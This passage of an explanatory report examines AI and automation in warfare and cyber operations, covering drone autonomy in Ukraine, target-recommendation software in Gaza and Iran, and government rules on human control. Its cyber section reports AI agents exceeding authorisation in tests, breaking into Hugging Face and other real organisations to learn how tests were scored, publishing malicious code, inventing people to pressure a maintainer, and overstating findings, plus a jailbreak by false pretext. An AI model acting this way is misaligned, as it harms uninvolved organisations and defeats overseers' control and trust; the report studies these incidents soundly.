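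Testing is meant to reduce these doubts, but so far it covers fairly easy cases. In the Ukrainian ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The trials didn't require drones to distinguish a Russian vehicle from a captured one, or a soldier from a farmer.

Money limits adoption too. Ukraine's arms industry could produce $55 billion to $60 billion worth of weapons a year but runs at 30% to 40% of capacity because the government can't afford more orders, according to LB.ua's *Drone Deal між Україною та США* (2026). Approval is a smaller problem. The defence ministry cleared 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment for purchase in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day. Armies at peace buy far more slowly, and the Australian Army Research Centre finds that other countries are still learning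 from Ukraine in a fragmented way.

Several of these obstacles could disappear within a year or two, since governments can change rules and developers can improve software. For now, the record in Ukraine is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that cheap, fast AI leads to decisions without a human. Both armies are under heavy pressure and have had cheap equipment that could replace the operator, but in most attacks they have used it to assist the operator.

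### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza provides the best-known example of software that recommends targets to people. The Israeli military has used one program, the Gospel, to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to propose individuals.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that intelligence officers used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, whereas the Gospel had produced 100 in a single day. That is more than 700 times the old rate. Kochavi was describing his own reform, so he had reason to choose an impressive day, and the figure doesn't show how good the targets were. But at that rate, the same staff could not have kept checking targets the old way.

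Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) summarises its main findings. Lavender used surveillance data to rate almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It produced a list of more than 37,000 people. The military approved its use about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample and finding that about 10% of the results were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

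One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. At that pace, a single officer could go through all 37,000 names in 26 working days. The officers said they often checked only that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This check catches only women listed by mistake, so a male policeman or aid worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's would pass.

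Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a person on the list entered his home, where the air force could then bomb him along with his family. The officers also said that the military preferred to use unguided bombs against junior militants, because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on them. Software had made junior militants easy to find, and cheap bombs made it seem worthwhile to kill them, even though neighbours died too.

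The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much that person checked. Only records of individual reviews could settle the dispute. The officers spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to shift blame to a machine, but several described the same routine, although doing so was against their own interest.

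It is harder to say whether the software caused the hurried reviews. According to +972, Israel had previously targeted people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers checked each case at length. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military decided to target junior members as well and pressed its officers for more targets. That decision created more cases than any staff could have checked carefully, and Lavender made it possible to act on the decision anyway. Without the software, the military might have killed fewer people from the list, or it might have bombed whole districts with even less information. The first seems more likely for strikes on named people at home, because someone has to identify each person and find their home first.

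### Maven in the war with Iran

The American system Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, proposes targets and helps staff match them with weapons. The research centre CSET reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting and wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If the 20 people shared the decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

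The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders said that their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had prepared many of the strikes before the war, when they could spend days on them. Fast software matters most for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a missile launcher leaving its shelter, but the totals don't separate these from targets planned in advance.

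There is no good reason to doubt that officers signed the orders, as Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, promised they would. It would be more informative to know how long they looked at each target and how often they rejected one.

The worst known error happened on the first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated intelligence that still showed the school building as part of the base. Those findings did not establish that Maven had proposed the target, and armies made such mistakes long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty maps and databases.

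Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI chooses targets badly, but it is relevant to the value of a human check. The officer who approves a strike usually works from the same database as the software. Somebody has to look at recent pictures of a building to notice that it has become a school, and a staff that plans a thousand strikes for one day has little time for that. Software could in principle make this check faster too, by comparing every target with the newest satellite image. Armies that want to save lives could use some of the staff time Maven frees to make these checks.

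### Would the strikes have happened anyway?

None of these wars began because machines had become cheap or fast, so they are more useful as evidence about delegation and the pace of strikes than about decisions to go to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with tanks, crewed aircraft and well over 100,000 soldiers. Israel's war in Gaza followed the Hamas attack. The United States and Israel opened the war with Iran using expensive bombers, fighters and missiles.

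Cheap drones have greatly increased the pace of attacks. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), or about 190 a day. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) reports that a Shahed, the most common type, costs Russia as little as $35,000. At that price, all the drones together would cost about $2 billion, and less in practice because many are plywood and foam decoys. The same number of missiles at $1 million each would cost over $57 billion. Russia could not have kept up such a campaign with missiles, so most of these attacks would not have happened without cheap drones. The attacks needn't have involved much AI, since a Shahed can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

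Cheap drones have also helped the defence. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, against more than $3 million for a Patriot missile. Officials claim a success rate above 60%, but in February 2026 the interceptors destroyed just over 1,500 drones in about 6,300 missions, a rate of 24%. The higher figure may leave out flights that never found a target. Even if every flight used up a $4,000 interceptor, each kill would cost about $17,000, half the price of a Shahed.

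Cheap drones have made large ground attacks harder. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, told The Times that reconnaissance drones find any concentration of troops within 40 kilometres of the front, and that attack drones would destroy armoured vehicles long before they reached the front. Russian assault groups now often consist of a few people on foot. A government that studies this war may conclude that a quick invasion has become less likely to succeed, which would make it less willing to attempt one.

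A lower threshold is most likely to appear in smaller raids. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and destroyed or damaged bombers. No crewed Ukrainian aircraft could have got there, and sending saboteurs onto the airfields would have been close to suicide. Two weeks later, Israeli agents inside Iran used small drones against air defences at the start of Israel's air campaign. The *Drone Primer* (2026), published by the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, concludes that drones greatly increased the damage a few special forces could do in both operations.

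The Ukrainian raid is the clearer case of drones making it easier to use force, because Ukraine had no other way to carry it out. But Ukraine had been at war for three years and already had strong reason to attack bombers that were attacking its cities. People flew the drones over the mobile phone network, with software to take over if the link failed, so they delegated little. Israel sent about 200 crewed aircraft against Iran on the first night, so its leaders were clearly willing to risk pilots, although the drones reduced that risk and may have made the decision easier.

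The most relevant incidents would be between countries at peace. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, some flying hundreds of kilometres into the country, and NATO aircraft shot several down. Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland. If the flight was a deliberate test of NATO, it is hard to imagine Russia sending 20 crewed bombers on the same route. But jamming may have led some of the drones astray, in which case nobody decided to send them into Poland. Ten days later, three crewed Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace without permission, so Russia was evidently willing to risk crews in a smaller violation. NATO let the fighters leave, although it had fired at the drones.

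To show that cheap drones lowered the threshold for using force, we would need to know what the government would have done without them. It might have done nothing, sent a crew, or fired a few expensive missiles and killed more people. The drone raid is an additional use of force only if the government would otherwise have done nothing. Records of such decisions usually stay secret for decades, and officials who write memoirs rarely mention raids they didn't order. Comparing countries with and without drones doesn't solve the problem either, because governments that expect to fight buy the most drones.

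## Cyber operations: automated responses and agents acting without authorization

Cyber incidents leave better records than drone raids, because computers log much of what happens on them. After several recent attacks, companies could work out which steps a person had approved and which a machine had taken alone. Machines made most routine security decisions on computer networks long before language models existed.

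### From blocked traffic to someone else's network

A company's filter may check a million connections a day. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need nearly 350 people on eight-hour shifts, so it lets the filter decide. Spam filters, firewalls and antivirus programs all act without asking anyone. Their owners accept this because most mistakes are small and easy to undo, but software can also take much more drastic action:

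| Action | What a mistake does | Time needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | A customer can't log in | Minutes, after a complaint |
| Isolating one machine | An office worker or a hospital ward loses a computer | Minutes to hours |
| Shutting down a service | Everyone who depends on it loses access | Hours to days, and some losses are permanent |
| Entering someone else's network | An uninvolved owner loses data, or a foreign government sees an attack | Often impossible to undo |

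An intruder can move from one computer to the next within minutes, often at night or at a weekend, so a fast response is useful. Whether it should be automatic depends on how much harm the response does when the alarm is false. In a hypothetical example, nine in ten of a company's alarms are false, and a real intruder does $100,000 of damage in the half hour a person takes to check. Waiting for the check therefore costs an average of $10,000 per alarm. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, isolating it immediately costs an average of $450 per alarm, so the company should automate that response. If wrongly shutting down the whole service costs $2 million, an automatic shutdown costs an average of $1.8 million per alarm, so the company should wait for the person.

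Even a mistaken block can do harm when it interrupts the response to an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, was investigating a break-in and tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial language models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

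Many copies of the same software can also fail at once, even without an attack. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that its customers' computers installed automatically. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

The case for automation is weakest when the response is to break into the machine that seems to be attacking, because that machine may belong to another victim. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, said in 2014 that the agency was developing a program that could strike back automatically. He worried that an attacker could make an attack seem to come from a third country, so that the program would hit a hospital there. His account remains unconfirmed. A warship's crew may have no other way to stop a missile, but the owner of a network can usually disconnect it,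 so striking back a few minutes sooner gains little.

### How much of a break-in people still did

Attackers automate too. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that intruders were using its language model, Claude, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, so the operators told it they worked for security firms testing defences.

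People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

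Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. At that rate, the same team could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The examples suggest an even larger saving of time, since an operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of machine work could supervise 24 break-ins at once. The operators probably spent some of the saved time checking results, because Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

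Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its estimate may leave out the people who built the software that controlled Claude and the other teams that apparently took over access to the networks later. The human share was therefore probably larger than 10% to 20%.

People were still involved in the most consequential decisions in this campaign, despite the low labour cost. A spy can wait ten minutes for approval because the target database will usually still be there. But it is unknown how carefully the operators checked, and ten minutes is not long to review four hours of work by a system that exaggerates its results.

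Cheaper labour could still lower the threshold for starting an operation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have seldom had strategic effects mainly because experts are scarce, and that AI will ease this shortage. The 2025 campaign supports the claim that AI can ease the shortage, but it provides little evidence about strategic effects, because the group stole information, which states did on a large scale long before they had AI.

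### Tests that reached real organizations

In 2026, AI agents (language models that work through many steps by themselves) attacked organizations that nobody had told them to attack. Developers and government institutes test how well agents can hack, partly to learn what criminals could do with them. In a typical test, the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the "flag".

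Three organizations disclosed that such tests had gone wrong: OpenAI in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Incident Report* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers authorized | Attacks on practice software, with no internet access and no contact between agents | Attacks on a practice network, which the instructions called a simulation without internet access | Attacks on a practice network, with internet access for downloading tools |
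| What the agents did | Broke into Hugging Face together | Entered the systems of three organizations | Took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations |
| Time before the testers noticed | Eight days after the break-in began | About three months in the earliest case | Up to three days |
| Known harm | Agents took credentials and some private data | Agents took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data | None found |

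OpenAI's tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. That is 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI started at least 20,000.

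Most of the agents on the board had been working on tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because most of the agents already had an answer that the test would have accepted.

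Some agents noted in their written reasoning that they had no permission, and one wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized". Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's system, and a third then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. No person took part in this exchange, although it looks like an approval procedure.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, agents caused an outage on an internal system. The security team repaired it and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been doing.

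Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with the help of AI, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software, but it had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. It also reported the attack to the police.

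OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a model had entered a real organization's systems. By the time of its disclosure, Anthropic had reached two affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, so they generally treated real systems as part of the exercise.

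One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. PyPI's security system removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One of those was a security company's scanner, which was exposed because it automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the company's credentials through the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

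Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The company trains those models and so has an interest in this view, which fits some cases better than others. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued.

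The 19 unsanctioned actions AISI found occurred in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. A configuration error also made the task look impossible within the rules in some runs, but agents took unsanctioned actions in correctly configured runs too.

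Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. No one knows how common it is outside such tests. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is about 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, but AISI used one hard challenge with an open internet connection, and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no connection.

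### Action without a decision

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign chose to let Claude work alone between approvals. No human at OpenAI decided to let agents attack Hugging Face, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. The attack therefore doesn't show that people now delegate such decisions more readily, though the lack of a human decision didn't make it less harmful.

People decided to run powerful agents with reduced safeguards and without monitoring that could stop them in time. Low cost probably affected that decision, because it let OpenAI run far more agents than its staff could watch. The agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or one every six seconds. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 73 eight-hour shifts to read them all. Wijk and colleagues, who had six days at OpenAI, gave much of the reading to AI agents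 that they describe as often unreliable.

A developer can reduce this danger with more automation. Software can stop the developer's own test without waiting for a person, because stopping it does little harm if the alarm is false. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but by then the agents had been working for up to three days. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, and OpenAI is spending more on software that monitors its models' reasoning.

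### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to bombing

Governments have seldom answered a cyberattack with military force. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia and responded with sanctions and criminal charges. In May 2019, Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

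The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found a similar reluctance in survey experiments published in 2019. Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack, even when they considered the attacks comparable in scale. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) goes further, concluding from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. In June 2019, the United States responded to the loss of a drone with a cyberattack on Iran instead of airstrikes, which fits that view.

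According to an article in War on the Rocks, cyber operations usually destroy less than other attacks, so launching or tolerating one can seem less serious. Drones have a similar effect, since governments use them more readily but also retaliate less when they lose one.

The evidence is weakest for the most dangerous situation, a military crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* says that nobody has experience of cyber operations in such a crisis, and that academic research can't fill the gap. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in quiet times but may push both sides towards war when it already seems close.

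In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study a crisis in which nuclear systems could be hacked. Fear that an enemy could hack their systems gave players no immediate reason to launch first. The researchers were more worried about overconfident attackers and, to a lesser extent, about players who responded to their own weaknesses by automating launch decisions or delegating them in advance. In that case, a cyber threat makes players more willing to delegate without provoking immediate retaliation.

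The peaceful record also depends on the attackers, because government hackers can choose operations they expect the victim to tolerate and call them off if a crisis gets worse. Nobody made that judgement for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The damage was still of a kind that governments have tolerated for decades, so they would probably continue to show restraint after many incidents like it. Restraint would be much harder if an agent cut off a city's water supply while two rivals were close to war.

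### Who did it?

Finding out who is responsible for a cyberattack often takes a long time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which 50 people, some of them current or former American officials, had to advise the president on an attack before anyone knew who was responsible. In the scenario, the cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots and critical infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

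The participants wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. They considered an attack by China an act of war, and wanted to act quickly to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both. While they were unsure who the culprit was, the possibility of further attacks made them favour more aggressive measures.

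They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous systems, and they didn't know what else a shutdown would disrupt.

A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A president who had already mobilized against China would then have needed China's help. The exercises lasted only two hours each, and nobody played China, so they are better evidence of what officials would need to know than of whether those officials would go to war. The scenario's 26 deaths also put it outside most of the research on restraint, because cyberattacks have rarely killed anyone directly.

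The danger is greater if the attack reaches nuclear systems. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes three ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that an opponent was attacking its nuclear forces. The state could mistake espionage for sabotage, find malware that had spread by accident from other military systems, or blame the opponent for a third party's operation. An unsupervised agent could cause any of these mistakes. The agents at Hugging Face collected credentials for many systems unrelated to their tasks, and a victim could easily interpret that as preparation for a larger attack.

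In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack and to help stop it. But the channel works only if the other side answers. The Pentagon said China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

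Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one. Records of the agents' actions and reasoning could make the explanation more convincing. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand such transcripts, but a company or government may be much less willing to show such records to a rival.

Governments also can't share information they don't have. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had asked about the attack in the first week, American officials might have denied responsibility in good faith. Their admission a few days later would have been harder to believe.

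## Government rules on which decisions stay with people

Governments also write rules in advance about which decisions a machine may take. These rules show how much officials are willing to delegate when they have months to think, and revisions show whether that is changing. The rules are weaker evidence of what happens in combat. Ukraine bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, yet the quadcopter test near Bakhmut reportedly went ahead.

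### What the American directive requires

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 American government paper, which explains that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and take care that the use is lawful. It doesn't require them to steer the weapon or approve each shot.

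The directive also requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. It needs new tests if its software changes, for example through machine learning.

An attack can comply with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons even with no human in the loop. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search four square kilometres of empty desert for tanks for half an hour. The weapon has passed its tests, and reconnaissance has found no civilians in the area. It destroys a tank that no person has seen. People decided when, where and why to attack, but nobody approved the attack on that tank. Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any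 particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Such a weapon does need a special review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. It needs a second approval before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the department to tell Congress.

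The directive's text, which AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* makes available, exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected, and which have no fully autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks, and fire only at objects
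- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

The second exemption covers the ships' guns that have fired automatically for decades, and it is justified mainly by the need for speed. It also covers defence against attacks by many weapons at once. Cheap drones make these attacks more common, so more decisions can fall under the exemption without a change to the rule.

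The third exemption was added in 2023. A gun on an uncrewed boat has no crew to protect, so officials accepted automatic fire there for a smaller benefit than on a crewed ship. This slightly lowered the threshold for delegation, although Horowitz called the whole revision "not a major policy change".

The directive does not cover some systems, including mines and cyber weapons. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems. The directive also largely excludes software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. This would close a large gap, because such software can influence far more attacks than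 any single drone can.

Some weapons the military classes as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep a person in control of them, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### The revision that Washington has ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The stated reason was the rapid development of AI. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report cited in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026).

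Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision would cut testing and make it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. He also warned that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into hitting the wrong people. If those people were civilians in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases there.

Congress may limit what the Pentagon can change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved a bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate version would still leave room for interpretation because it keeps the word "appropriate".

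The changes the Pentagon has announced mostly concern how quickly weapons reach the troops. In a September memo, Hegseth told officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo did not change the rules on operational use (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", presumably by making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

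Quicker reviews of weapons can weaken human control if they miss faults, even though buying weapons faster isn't the same as letting them decide more. There are already signs of weak oversight. Congress's audit office questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Those ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, but the office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, which is hardly enough to supervise the rest.

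### The British debate

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes this alongside the American and NATO wording. All three contain the word "appropriate", and none of the quoted phrases requires a person to approve each attack.

Some British officials want to go further and make human involvement optional, according to the newspaper report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must always be a human in the loop, but indicated that machines might choose targets themselves in exceptional circumstances. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that when asked about the existing rules, he replied "we'll stick to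 them". His two positions are hard to reconcile unless the rules already allow such exceptions, which the word "context-appropriate" would permit.

The British government published a Defence Investment Plan in June. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, published by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, reports that under the plan at least some weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. It also describes a programme for up to 24 armed drones that would accompany Apache helicopters by 2030. If that account is right, Britain is preparing to delegate more targeting decisions to machines, and can do so without abandoning its 2022 wording. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, adds that the defence ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert group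 and exempted a £100 million AI taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls.

Officials may be moving ahead of the public here, since Britons gave the automatic defence system its lowest rating in Jungherr and colleagues' survey.

### The reasons officials give

A rival that skips human approval gains an advantage only where approval takes too long, needs too many people or depends on a radio link that may fail. One British official, quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Rivals' conduct can make delegation more urgent, but it is an argument for delegation only where at least one of those three conditions holds.

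Hegseth cited both speed and cost as reasons for the new command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that war is changing faster than "the process to support it", and that cheap computing and manufacturing have made precise, low-cost strikes more widespread. He was talking about how the Pentagon buys and organises its weapons, and did not argue that a person takes too long to approve a shot.

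None of these officials cited jamming, although it best explains the autonomy in Ukraine's drones. Semafor mentions it only when describing what happens in Ukraine. Jamming would justify an exception only for weapons that lose contact with their operators, whereas an argument about ruthless rivals could justify one for almost any weapon.

### Nuclear pledges

For nuclear weapons, most governments have made firmer promises. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects them:

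| State | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| Britain and France (2022, with the United States) | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China (2024, with the United States) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" |
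| India (2026) | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use as a principle |

The list contains no pledge from Israel or North Korea. In its sentence, Pakistan mainly approves of what other states have promised, although it also endorsed a 2024 summit document on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The American, British and French promises are the broadest, because they cover the steps that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. China's promise with the United States and India's statement cover only the decision. But a promise about "informing" doesn't limit what a machine may contribute. Suppose software estimates a 95% chance that an attack is under way and drafts three possible nuclear strikes in response. An officer reads them to the president, who has four minutes to choose one. A government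 could claim that this keeps every promise in the table, although the software has determined nearly everything the president knows about the attack.

The pledges don't specify how much of a warning may come from AI, whether anyone must see the original sensor data, or how much time a leader must be given to think. Even the Soviet Dead Hand system might have satisfied some of them, because it left the final decision to an officer. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have not agreed on what "human control" and "human in the loop" mean. Russia objects to using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

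Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. This fits Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability. The pledges are good evidence that secure nuclear powers want people to make the final decision, but they give less assurance about less secure ones.

### The Geneva conference

Other weapons have no comparable set of promises, and many states want a treaty. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reached a two-year compromise in Geneva on 21 November 2026. A group of experts will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

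Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a treaty, which they wanted to finish within a year, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026). Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

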